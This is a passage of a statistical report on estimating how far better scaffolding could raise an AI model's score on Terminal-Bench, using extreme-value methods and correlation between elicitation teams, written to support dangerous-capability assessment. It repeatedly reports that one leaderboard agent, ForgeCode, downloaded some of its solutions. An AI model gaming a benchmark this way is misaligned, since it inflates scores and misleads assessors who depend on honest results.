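The simplest shape is the uniform distribution, in which every score between a lower and an upper limit is equally likely. Nine scores divide that interval into ten gaps: one below the worst score, eight between neighbouring scores and one above the best. Each gap has the same expected length, because nothing distinguishes one position from another. The observed range covers eight of the ten, so the expected length of the gap above the best is an eighth of the expected range. For n teams the estimate is

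E − B ≈ (best − worst) / (n − 1)

For the nine scores, this adds (79.8 − 58.0)/8, or 2.7 points, to the top score, giving an endpoint of 82.5. Without ForgeCode, it adds (75.3 − 58.0)/7, or 2.5 points, giving an endpoint of 77.8 (own calculation). ForgeCode scored 79.8, two points above the second endpoint. Downloaded solutions could have raised its score, but the estimate could equally be too low.

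The estimate is imprecise even if the scores are uniform. The chance that the top gap exceeds t times the observed range is (1 + t)^−(n − 1). For nine teams, this falls to 5% when t is 0.45, or 9.9 points. The 95% upper bound on the endpoint is therefore 89.7, or 84.5 without ForgeCode (own calculation). An assessor who reports 82.5 should also report this bound.

The worst team also has as much influence on the range as the best. Suppose a tenth organisation entered a careless scaffold that scored 30%. The range would grow to 49.8 points and the estimated endpoint would rise from 82.5 to 85.3 (own calculation), although the new score would reveal nothing about what good scaffolds can do. The formula is only reasonable if the worst team plausibly belongs to the same population as the best. Claude Code's 58.0 may not meet this condition, given how much of it came from defective tasks, but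 leaving it out only lowers the endpoint to 82.2.

### What a normal distribution implies

A normal distribution has no upper limit, but it gives an expected best score for any number of teams. That score is the mean plus c standard deviations, where c is the constant already used to correct the best score for luck. The value of c follows from the chance that all n independent scores are below x, which is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that one score is below x. The constant is 1.49 for nine teams, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

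The following table applies these constants to the nine Opus 4.6 scores and compares them with the uniform distribution (own calculation):

| Number of teams | Uniform | Normal | Uniform, without ForgeCode | Normal, without ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| 10 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 75.7 | 77.4 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 86.5 | 77.6 | 83.1 |

With all nine scores included, the estimates from the two distribution shapes are within a point of each other for up to 20 teams, but differ by more than four points at 100 teams. The observed scores are not enough to tell which shape is right. The normal distribution implies an expected range of 20.0 points for nine teams, and the actual range is 21.8, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

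An assessor who pays for a tenth team has a 10% chance of raising the best score. When the score does rise, the gain averages 3.6 points under the normal distribution and 2.5 under the uniform, so the expected gain from a tenth team is about 0.4 points under the normal and 0.25 under the uniform. The 0.4 is an average over all the sets of nine scores that could have occurred. Given the actual scores, the chance of beating ForgeCode's 79.8 is 9.4% and the expected gain is 0.44 points, allowing for the uncertainty in a mean and standard deviation estimated from nine scores. Treating the fitted curve as exact would give only 6% and 0.2 points (own calculation).

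The expected best score grows slowly with the number of teams because high scores quickly become rare. The best of n teams typically scores near the level that one team in n exceeds. In a normal distribution, about one team in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean, one in 44 more than two, and one in 741 more than three. Moving the best score from one standard deviation to two takes about seven times as many teams, and moving it from two to three takes about 17 times as many again. *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) gives the growth for very large n as the square root of 2 ln n, which keeps rising but needs enormous numbers of teams to rise far.

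No team can score above 100%, but this limit hardly matters for the Terminal-Bench scores. The fitted curve puts about one team in 310,000 above 100%, and about one in 33,000 above 96.6%, which may be the highest possible score on the unrepaired test (own calculation). The normal model can fail with far fewer teams, however, because the endpoint, the highest score these teams could reach, may be well below either figure. If the endpoint is 83%, the model's expected best score of 86.5% for 100 teams is already impossible. On a saturated test, the model can fail with only a few teams. In the first hacking contest, the seven agents averaged 17.4 out of 20 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the model's expected best of seven is 20.6, which is above the maximum score (own calculation).

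The standard deviation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 12.9 points. With the mean held at 69.5, the expected best score among 100 teams ranges from 81.1 to 101.9 across that interval. The expected gain from adding a tenth team ranges only from 0.2 to 0.7 points (own calculation). *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) describes the same effect in estimates of future rainfall and other extremes. A model can estimate the maximum of many more observations than it was fitted to, but the uncertainty "generally grows alarmingly" with their number.

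More data does not correct the error from assuming the wrong shape of distribution. Blatman and colleagues drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail and used a normal approximation to estimate how often a value would exceed a high threshold. The true rate was 5%. The estimate was too low for 68% of samples of ten and 71% of samples of 30. They also regard statistical tests of normality as unreliable on samples this small. Benchmark scores have a maximum, so they may have a short upper tail, in which case the normal model would overstate the best score of a large group. An assessor with nine scores has little basis for ruling out either error.

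### How the shape near the top changes the answer

What matters most for the endpoint is how common teams are just below it. Write W for the full range from the lowest possible score to the endpoint, and suppose that a team finishes within y points of the endpoint with probability

(y/W)^k

When k is 1, scores are uniformly distributed and 5% of teams score within the top 5% of the range, compared with only 0.25% when k is 2. Sabhapandit shows that the typical distance between the best score and the endpoint shrinks as n^(−1/k) when the number of teams, n, is large. Halving that distance takes twice as many teams when k is 1, four times as many when k is 2 and eight times as many when k is 3.

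For any number of teams, the expected gap as a share of the full range is the product

k/(k + 1) × 2k/(2k + 1) × … × nk/(nk + 1)

With nine teams this is 10% for k = 1 and 28% for k = 2. The full range is unknown, but the observed range can stand in for it. For k = 2, nine scores cover 66% of the full range on average, so the expected gap is 28/66, or about 0.43, of the expected observed range. Multiplying by 21.8 gives a gap of 9.3 points. The next table repeats this for three values of k (own calculation):

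| k | Gap with 9 teams (% of full range) | With 20 teams | With 100 teams | Estimated endpoint, nine scores | Without ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 82.5 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 8.8 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 42 | 33 | 19 | 96.6 | 89.6 |

So the same best and worst scores are consistent with an endpoint barely above ForgeCode and with one close to full marks. The choice of k moves the estimate by 14 points, while the decision about ForgeCode moves it by five to seven.

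One reason to suspect that k is above 1 is that a scaffold can lose points in several separate ways, such as through a poor prompt, missing tools and bad use of time. Suppose a team's total shortfall is the sum of three independent losses, each about as likely to be close to zero as slightly larger. The team then comes within y of the endpoint only if all three losses are small, and the chance of that falls as y³. If k is 3, the uniform estimate of 82.5 would be far too low.

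If every competent scaffold instead solves the same tasks and then gets stuck at the same obstacle, many teams score just below the endpoint and k is below 1. At k = ½, the expected gap with nine teams is under 2% of the full range, and the endpoint estimated from the nine scores is 80.3 (own calculation). An assessor can in principle estimate k from the scores, but the estimate depends on the highest scores, and there are few of those.

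The assessor can give the chance of a new best and the percentile that the best team probably exceeds without knowing the shape of the distribution. The chance of a new best requires only that the teams be exchangeable, while the percentile also requires that they be independent. The expected gain from one more team is less certain, but for the nine scores it is below half a point under both the uniform and normal distributions. Any estimate of the endpoint should be reported with the value of k used to calculate it.

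### When later teams learn from earlier ones

Organisations read each other's code and papers, so a scaffold built in June may start from the best design from March. The scores are then not exchangeable, because anyone who knew the dates would expect the later entry to score higher. *Records in a changing world* covers the general case, where each entry has its own distribution and the chance of a record depends on how all the distributions compare.

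If a newcomer builds three independent scaffolds of the ordinary kind, tests them fairly and enters the best, it counts as three ordinary teams. After nine earlier entries, its chance of a new best is therefore 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. A newcomer with nine independent attempts has a 50% chance. The 1/(n + 1) rule, where n is the number of earlier entries, gives a minimum chance of a new best if new teams are at least as good as the old ones, but the true chance may be lower if they are weaker.

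A team that copies the leading scaffold and repairs its failures is harder to account for, because it no longer resembles a draw from the old pool. It may be very likely to set a new best, and the nine scores put no upper limit on its gain. The percentile results still describe the old pool, and the estimated endpoint of 82.5 then describes only what teams would have reached by working separately.

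Submission dates allow a rough check for learning. If the scores of nine entries were unrelated to their dates, six or more entries would set a new best (counting the first) only 1.4% of the time, and five or more would do so 7.6% of the time (own calculation). Counts that high suggest that later teams are better. Gorinova and colleagues list ranks but no dates for the Opus 4.6 entries, so an assessor would need to get the dates from the leaderboard's records. A low count would not rule out learning, since nine entries are too few to reveal a modest improvement. The count can also be high without learning, because a team that fails to beat the leader may decide not to submit.

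## Extrapolating to the highest attainable score

The estimated endpoint for the nine Opus 4.6 scores ranged from 82.5 to 96.6, depending on the value assumed for k, the exponent that describes how quickly teams become rare just below the endpoint. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and upper tails, offers ways to estimate k from the scores instead. It works best with hundreds or thousands of observations. Its formulas still produce estimates from only nine, but these can be worthless, and an assessor needs to know how to recognise when they are.

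### The three limit types

Suppose an assessor could repeat the whole exercise many times, each time with n new teams, and write down the best score from every round. If n is large and the best scores settle into a stable pattern after shifting and rescaling, that pattern has to be one of three distributions. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2017), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, combine them in one formula. The chance that the rescaled best score is below x is

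exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter ξ (xi) determines the distribution's type. If ξ is positive, the distribution is Fréchet, which has no upper limit and in which very high values stay fairly common. If ξ is zero, it is Gumbel, in which high values become rare roughly exponentially. If ξ is negative, it is Weibull, which has a finite upper limit.

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so the Fréchet type is impossible. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, make the same argument about a neural network's error, which also has an upper limit. They add that standard fitting methods often return a positive ξ anyway. The Gumbel type is harder to exclude because some distributions with a finite endpoint belong to it. Values near the endpoint of such a distribution are so rare that a sample seldom includes one.

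For the Weibull type, ξ is −1/k. Uniform scores have k = 1 and ξ = −1, and k = 3 gives ξ = −1/3. The closer ξ is to zero, the further the endpoint tends to lie above the best score.

An assessor has only one best score, which is not enough to fit a distribution of best scores. A related theorem makes use of several high scores. The assessor picks a threshold u and measures how far each higher score exceeds it. If u is high enough, the chance that such a score exceeds it by more than y is approximately

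(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution, and σ is a scale measured in points. When ξ is negative, the chance falls to zero at y = σ/|ξ|. As Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) write in *Extreme Binary Classification*, the endpoint is therefore approximately

E = u + σ/|ξ|

Dividing by |ξ| makes the result unstable. Suppose scores above a threshold of 70 exceed it by 5 points on average. The average excess in this distribution is σ/(1 − ξ), so the endpoint is 80 if ξ is −1, 85 if it is −1/2, 95 if it is −1/4 and an impossible 125 if it is −1/10 (own calculation). A handful of scores is too few to determine which of these values of ξ is correct.

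### Fitting the tail to nine scores

One of the standard methods that Fraga Alves and colleagues tested, the moment estimator, calculates ξ and σ from the average excess and the average squared excess. The assessor still has to decide how many of the top scores to use. The following table applies the method to the nine scores with every possible choice from two to eight (own calculation):

| Top scores used | Threshold | Estimated ξ | Estimated endpoint |
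|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7 | −0.30 | 87.0 |
| 3 | 71.9 | −1.63 | 79.5 |
| 4 | 69.9 | −1.40 | 79.4 |
| 5 | 66.9 | −1.93 | 78.2 |
| 6 | 66.5 | −0.77 | 81.6 |
| 7 | 62.9 | −1.64 | 77.8 |
| 8 | 58.0 | −2.65 | 75.9 |

Five of the seven endpoints are below 79.8, a score that ForgeCode has already reached. The formula allows this. The estimates also don't stabilize as the number of scores changes, so an assessor could get almost any answer between 76 and 87 by choosing the threshold.

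Fraga Alves and colleagues propose a general endpoint estimator that does not use ξ. It starts from the best score and adds a weighted average of gaps between lower scores, so the estimate cannot fall below the best score. It has one setting, for which Gruffaz and colleagues suggest the square root of the sample size, which is three for nine scores. With that setting, the estimator adds 0.32 times the gap between fourth and fifth place and 0.26 times the gap between fourth and sixth. The estimated endpoint is 81.8, or 77.2 without ForgeCode (own calculation).

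These results look more sensible, but the estimator is stable partly because it adds little to the best observed score. If k is 1, the best of nine teams falls short of the endpoint by an average of 10% of the full range, and the estimator adds back 8.5%. If k is 2, the average shortfall is 28% and the estimator adds only 6.4% (own calculation). With so few teams, an assessor who relied on the estimator would usually underestimate the endpoint, by a wide margin if k is above 1.

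### The gap between first and second place

Robson and Whitlock proposed a much simpler estimate in 1964. Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, along with eight others. Write B for the best score and S for the second best. If scores near the top are uniform, the gap above the best score has the same expected length as the gap just below it, so

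E ≈ B + (B − S) = 2B − S

For the nine scores this is 2 × 79.8 − 75.3, or 84.3.

The same assumption gives an upper limit. For any given second-best score, the best score is equally likely to be anywhere between S and the endpoint. It has a 5% chance of being in the lowest twentieth of that interval. Otherwise B − S is at least a twentieth of E − S, so with 95% confidence

E ≤ B + 19(B − S)

ForgeCode leads Capy by 4.5 points, which puts the limit at 165. On a scale that ends at 100, that says nothing.

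Without ForgeCode, whose agent downloaded some of its solutions, the top two are Capy at 75.3 and Terminus-KIRA at 74.7. The estimated endpoint falls to 75.9. The upper limit, which was useless with ForgeCode included, falls to 86.7 and now appears informative.

But the upper limit of 86.7 depends on the 0.6-point gap between Capy and Terminus-KIRA, which could easily be due to chance. If Capy had passed one more trial, the limit would have risen by 4.5 points. Random variation in the two teams' runs gives the limit a standard error of about 35 points. If the teams had tied, the formula would have put both the endpoint and its upper limit at their shared score, leaving no room for improvement (own calculation).

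The limit also assumes that k is 1 near the top. Beirlant and colleagues give a more general version by Cooke, in which the multiplier of 19 rises to 38 for k = 2 and 58 for k = 3. The expected gap above the best score is also k times the gap below it. The next table shows the effect (own calculation):

| k | Estimate, nine scores | 95% upper limit | Estimate without ForgeCode | 95% upper limit |
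|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3 | 165 | 75.9 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 88.8 | 253 | 76.5 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 341 | 77.1 | 110 |

Even without the disputed entry, the scores set a useful limit only if k is close to 1, and eight scores are too few for the assessor to check that. A method based on the top two scores also depends heavily on the leader's score, so an assessor should rerun the leader's scaffold before using such a method.

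### How endpoint estimators perform in simulations

In a simulation the researcher chooses the true endpoint and can measure how far each estimate misses it. Fraga Alves and colleagues generated 300 samples of 1,000 values from each of several distributions. One of these had values between 0 and 1, so its errors can be read as percentages of the full range:

| Estimator | Average error, k = 2 (%) | Average error, k = 5 (%) |
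|---|---|---|
| Highest observed value | 2.7 | 18.7 |
| General endpoint estimator | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| Moment estimator | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| Generalised Pareto fit | 1.4 | 9.5 |

When k was 5, the highest of 1,000 values still fell short of the true endpoint by 19% of the range, and the most accurate estimator halved that error. This overstates how accurate the estimators would be in practice, because Fraga Alves and colleagues report each one at the number of top values that minimised its error, and finding that number requires knowing the true endpoint.

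Using too few top values makes the estimates vary widely from sample to sample (high variance), and using too many makes them wrong on average (bias). The moment estimator and the generalised Pareto fit were very unstable until they used more than 100 top values, or about 300 in the harder cases, which is far more than the nine scores.

Beirlant and colleagues ran a larger test for earthquakes caused by gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen. For each of three true maximum magnitudes, they generated 5,000 samples of 250 magnitudes and applied nine estimators. The two estimators with the lowest bias were among the worst on mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance. When the true maximum was 4.5, the highest tested, eight of the nine estimators were too low on average. The upper limits were also too low more often than their stated 90% confidence allowed, especially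 when the true maximum was high. For an assessor of dangerous capabilities, underestimating the maximum is worse than overestimating it, because it makes the model look closer to its limit than it is.

Groningen also provides a real example of a maximum that was estimated too low. In 1995 the Dutch meteorological institute estimated the maximum possible earthquake magnitude there at 3.3. It raised the estimate to 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004, and in 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 damaged buildings near the village of Huizinge.

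Very large samples do not fully solve the problem. Junike and Oesting applied extreme-value theory to the pricing errors of a neural network, using test sets of 100,000 points. Their estimates of how often an error would exceed a given size were accurate up to the size exceeded by one error in 10,000. Each test set had only about ten errors above that size, and the estimates there became unreliable because the endpoint was uncertain.

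### Where similar extrapolations have worked

The closest successful example is the tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training a model, such as the learning rate. In random search, the researcher tries settings at random and keeps the best result. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models in each of three scenarios to estimate the best result that any settings could give. The scenarios covered a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier.

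Their method derives the shape of the tail from how the error behaves near the best settings, where it rises with the square of the distance from them. The settings whose error is within y of the minimum therefore fill a region whose width grows as √y and whose volume grows as y^(d/2), where d is the number of hyperparameters that matter. The exponent k is therefore d/2, so if six hyperparameters matter, k is 3.

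Lourie and colleagues added a term for the luck of each training run, and tested it by retraining some image classifiers 128 times each. The resulting curve matched the best 34% to 57% of results, depending on the scenario. When they tried to extrapolate from only 48 runs, confidence bands that didn't use the theory became uninformative after 8 runs, while those based on the theory extended beyond all 48. The central estimates improved much less, because an unrepresentative sample skewed both methods' estimates in the same way.

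Teams building scaffolds satisfy few of these conditions. Lourie and colleagues drew every setting independently from a distribution they had chosen, but nobody knows the distribution that organisations and their ideas come from. Scaffolds also differ in design decisions, such as whether the agent has a debugger, and there is no reason to expect scores to fall off smoothly around the best design.

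An assessor could recreate some of these conditions within one scaffold by choosing its settings at random and running the full test each time. At about $400 per run, 48 runs of Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench would cost about $19,000 (own calculation). The resulting endpoint would apply only to that scaffold's settings.

Another parallel comes from combinatorial optimisation, where the task is to find the best of a huge number of arrangements, such as the shortest route through a list of cities. A heuristic is a program that finds a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. Golden and Alt (1979) and Giddings, Rardin and Uzsoy (2014) considered how to estimate the true optimum from independent heuristic runs, which correspond to the elicitation teams. A researcher can rerun the same program from random starting points as often as the budget allows, and can check the method on problems small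 enough to solve exactly. An assessor cannot run the same check, because they have no models with a known ceiling. The runs also share the heuristic's weaknesses, so repeating it will not reveal arrangements it can never reach.

A third example is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, in which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that appear only after many thousands of queries. For each query they measured the probability that the model would produce an unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted each probability p to −log(−log p), a scale on which they expected the upper tail to be of the Gumbel type. If it is, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given level falls in nearly a straight line as the level rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest values and extended it.

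They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to all the converted values did worse. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. A normal distribution may therefore be a poor way to predict the best score among many teams, since it can fit the middle of the scores well and still be wrong at the top.

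Jones and colleagues had at least ten times as many observations as an assessor with nine teams. One prompt had generated all the queries for a given substance, so the sample and the forecast came from the same source. They could also accept larger errors. Being wrong by a factor of ten can be acceptable for a probability of one in a million, but it would turn 2.7 points of headroom into 27. And they forecast the highest value among a stated number of queries, which is easier than finding a limit that no query could exceed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extends this work with a more efficient way to measure each query's probability, but it too extrapolates across queries, not teams.

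### Ties, improving methods and unsampled methods

Extreme-value formulas treat scores as continuous, but test scores change in steps of one task or one trial. Robson and Whitlock's formula fails on both hacking contests of March 2025. In the first, four agents tied at the top with 19 of 20 challenges, so the formula puts both the endpoint and its upper limit at 19. In the second, the top two agents solved 20 and 5 of 62 challenges, and the upper limit is 305 (own calculation). The agents ran different models, but the formula would fail in the same way if they had all run the same one.

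Beirlant and colleagues' data also had many ties, because the earthquake catalogue rounds magnitudes to one decimal place. They added a random number to each tied value, up to half a rounding step in either direction. This did little harm with 250 magnitudes. If an assessor did the same to the scores of the four tied agents, the gap between first and second place would come entirely from the random numbers.

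The formulas also require every score to come from the same distribution. Beirlant and colleagues checked this by repeating their analysis on recent earthquakes alone, and found no sign of change. Elicitation scores can violate this requirement because scaffolds improve and teams copy each other. When several teams adopt the leader's design, their scores bunch just below the top, so the gap shrinks and the estimated endpoint falls. The estimate then implies that little progress remains, even though the model has not changed and the next new idea may be as useful as the last.

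Even a perfect estimate would apply only to teams like those sampled. In the earlier example of four command-line agents that scored 52, 55, 57 and 58, Robson and Whitlock's estimate is 59 and the 95% limit is 77 (own calculation). The true endpoint for such agents was 60, which is within the limit, but the model's ceiling was 85, 8 points above it.

Seismologists face the same difficulty in Groningen. When applied to the record of earthquakes caused by gas extraction, the nine estimators give a maximum magnitude between 3.61 and 3.80. Experts believe the magnitude could reach 7.25 if extraction triggered a natural fault, though they have found no evidence that this will happen. They based the higher figure on knowledge of a different mechanism, because they could not have derived it from the record of small earthquakes. An assessor needs the same kind of knowledge about tools and methods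 that no team has tried.

### How a change of scale changes the answer

An assessor can try to avoid impossible values by converting the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, and 100% becomes infinite. Any finite result then converts back to a score below 100%. The following table compares the two scales (own calculation):

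| Calculation | Percentage scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Robson and Whitlock, nine scores | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 95% upper limit | 165 | 99.8 |
| Robson and Whitlock, without ForgeCode | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 95% upper limit | 86.7 | 84.9 |
| Uniform over the full range, nine scores | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| 95% upper limit | 89.7 | 86.4 |
| Expected best of 100 teams, normal distribution | 86.5 | 84.0 |

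The conversion barely changes the point estimates but has a larger effect on the upper limits, lowering the limit of 165 to 99.8. The new limit is no more informative than the old one, even though it looks like a valid result, because the conversion would have put any limit below 100.

Converting scores to log-odds can also change the type of tail. If the endpoint is below 100%, k stays the same near the endpoint. If the endpoint is exactly 100%, the converted scores have no upper limit, and their tail is of the Gumbel type. An assessor who assumes a finite endpoint in log-odds therefore also assumes that teams of this kind could never solve every task.

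With more data, the scale can matter much less. Beirlant and colleagues used the 125 largest earthquakes in their data to estimate the largest possible magnitude, once from magnitudes and once from the energy released, which grows exponentially with magnitude. The estimates were 3.77 and 3.75, with 90% upper limits of 4.04 and 3.98.

### When to report a number

An endpoint is worth reporting as a number when the assessor has dozens of independent attempts from a documented source and a reason other than the scores themselves to expect the distribution to have a particular shape near the top. The smallest sample described here that supported a useful extrapolation was the 48 runs of Lourie and colleagues, who had derived that shape in advance. A random search over one scaffold's settings could meet this standard, but a public leaderboard with nine entries does not.

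A practical check is to calculate the upper limit under every choice a reasonable critic might make: with and without disputed entries, with k from 1 to 3, and on both scales. If some of these limits reach the highest score the test allows, the data provide no useful limit. The highest possible score on the unrepaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 may be 96.6%. The nine Opus 4.6 scores give limits of 165 and 99.8 with ForgeCode, and 98.4 without it when k is 2.

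Reporting only the central estimate would be misleading. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could reach 85% on this test. The estimate of 84.3% would put Opus 4.6 just below that threshold, but the equally defensible estimate of 88.8% for k = 2 would put it above. The assessor should instead report that the highest score is 79.8%, or 75.3% if ForgeCode's entry is invalid, and that the nine scores give no useful upper limit on what similar teams could reach. The assessor can also include a forecast for a stated number of further teams, along with the distribution it assumes.

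## How shared tools and methods reduce the number of independent teams

The estimates so far have treated the nine Opus 4.6 scores as independent draws. But the organisations that produced them run the same model, read each other's code and follow the same advice, so a weakness in one scaffold is likely to occur in others. This greatly affects any conclusion about the model's ceiling, though it makes almost no difference to a forecast about more teams of the same kind.

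### What the teams have in common

All nine teams use the same model, Opus 4.6. If it cannot do a task under any permitted method, every team fails that task, and the failure is part of the ceiling. But a model also has habits that better elicitation could correct, such as declaring a task finished without checking the result. If no team corrects such a habit, they all lose the same points.

Scaffolds are often based on one another. Terminal-Bench publishes Terminus 2, and Terminus-KIRA, judging by its name, is a modified version of it. Teams on a leaderboard also share the software that launches and grades the tasks, and their scaffolds can be incompatible with it in the same way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes such a fault in a coding test. The scaffolds Pi and OpenCode both gave the agent a copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's copy. In 13 trials,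 an agent rebuilt a component for its own copy, and the grader then crashed. If both scaffolds lost the same number of trials to this fault, comparing their scores would not reveal it.

Scaffold developers take prompt advice from the same guides, and many write their code with AI coding assistants, which may suggest the same design to everyone. Teams that reach a model only through its developer's paid interface may all be unable to fine-tune it or read its full reasoning, which can lower all their scores. If every agent could find published solutions online, every score would instead be too high by a similar amount.

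### A loss that every team shares

Let C be the model ceiling, as before. Leaving luck aside, team i's score is

X_i = C − L − D_i

where L is the loss that all the teams share and D_i is the loss that belongs to team i alone. The common part of every score is C − L. The difference between two teams' scores is then

X_i − X_j = D_j − D_i

The difference between two teams' scores depends only on the teams' own losses, not on the model's capability C or the shared loss L. The range and standard deviation depend only on such differences, so they don't measure L. But the headroom is L plus the best team's own loss. The same spread could occur with a shared loss of zero or 30 points.

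In the earlier example of four command-line agents, the missing debugger lowered every team's score by 25 points, and the teams' own losses were 8, 5, 3 and 2 points.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for panels of AI judges, which are models that grade another model's answers. When each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, the judges' expected disagreement depends only on the independent parts. They also prove that the judges' scores cannot identify the shared error, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality or an extra assumption. For elicitation, the outside measure could be a result from a method that none of the teams used.

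A shrinking spread of scores does not by itself show that a model has little capability left to elicit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly. Groups of copies of one model answered separately and then debated for three rounds. Debate reduced disagreement within the groups by 93%, but the variance of the error that all copies shared changed by a median of only 0.9%. Elicitation teams that copy each other could likewise converge on similar scores while their shared error stays almost the same.

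### One effective number for the average, another for the best

To measure how much the teams share, imagine repeating the whole exercise with other groups of teams, each with its own shared tools and habits. The shared loss L would vary from group to group, and the own losses would vary within each group. If the two are independent, the correlation between two teams in the same group is

r = Var(L) / (Var(L) + Var(D))

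Call the total variance of a score σ². The average of n scores has variance σ²(r + (1 − r)/n), because averaging shrinks the own parts and leaves the shared part alone. An average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of teams for an average:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine teams with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent teams. The equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, so at this correlation a thousand teams count as fewer than two. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the formula to repeated answers from one language model and reports correlations from 0.53 to 0.97. At those correlations, nine answers are equivalent to between 1.7 and 1.03 independent ones (own calculation).

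An assessor of remaining capability usually wants the best score, and for that the effective number is different. The shared part moves all the scores together, so on average it adds nothing to the lead of the best over the mean. That lead comes from the own parts, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − r). The expected best is therefore

mean + c × σ√(1 − r)

where c is the constant already used for the expected best of n teams. With nine teams and r = 0.5 this is 1.49 × 0.71, or 1.05 standard deviations above the mean. Four independent teams would give 1.03 and five would give 1.16, so interpolation puts the effective number at about 4.2. For 100 teams at the same correlation, the effective number is about 16 for the best and still just under 2 for the average (own calculation).

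The larger number should not reassure the assessor much, because it applies only to the expected best score. An unlucky shared part lowers the best score by as much as it lowers the average. With r = 0.5, the best score of nine teams has a standard deviation of 0.82σ, compared with 0.60σ if the teams were independent (own calculation).

Replacing nine with 4.2 in the earlier forecasts would also be a mistake, because it would count the correlation twice. The formula for the expected best uses σ, the total standard deviation, but the measured 6.75 points already reflect only the teams' own parts of the scores. A tenth team that shares the same tools is still exchangeable with the nine, so its chance of a new best remains 10% whatever r is.

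Shared tools do change what can be inferred about the wider pool of possible teams. With nine independent teams, the chance that none is in the top tenth of that pool is 39%. If the teams' scores are correlated at r = 0.5, the chance rises to 61% (own calculation, assuming normal distributions), because one weak set of shared tools can hold back all nine.

### Why one set of scores cannot reveal the correlation

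The nine teams share a single value of L, and one observation of a quantity is not enough to estimate how much it varies. The measured standard deviation of 6.75 is therefore equally consistent with a total standard deviation of 6.75 if r = 0, 9.5 if r = 0.5, and 15.1 if r = 0.8 (own calculation). Adding more teams that use the same tools would give a more precise estimate of how much the teams' own parts vary, but would leave r as uncertain as before.

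An assessor could estimate r from the scores of many models under the same scaffolds, given an outside measure for each model, such as the best valid score anyone later obtained from it. If all the scaffolds fell far short of that score on some models and came close on others, their losses moved together, and the assessor could estimate r from those shortfalls. The correlation of the raw scores would be misleading, because raw scores also rise and fall together when some models are simply better. The later score is only a lower bound on the model's ceiling, so the shared losses may be larger than they appear.

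Results for each task are easier to get, and they show which teams fail on the same tasks and so add little to each other. But differences in difficulty create a correlation even between teams that share no tools or methods. If half the tasks were trivial and the other half impossible, two unrelated teams would have identical results. An assessor therefore has to compare teams on tasks of similar difficulty, and it remains unclear whether the tasks that every team failed reflect shared methods or difficulty.

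### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs from one specification for deciding, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, which consisted of one million more.

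The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently (own calculation from the published failure counts). In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's statistic for the excess was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

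Different training did not prevent the overlap. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. If so, elicitation teams could share a loss without seeing each other's code.

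Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. A recent repetition with AI programmers supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original experiment's specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million more. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

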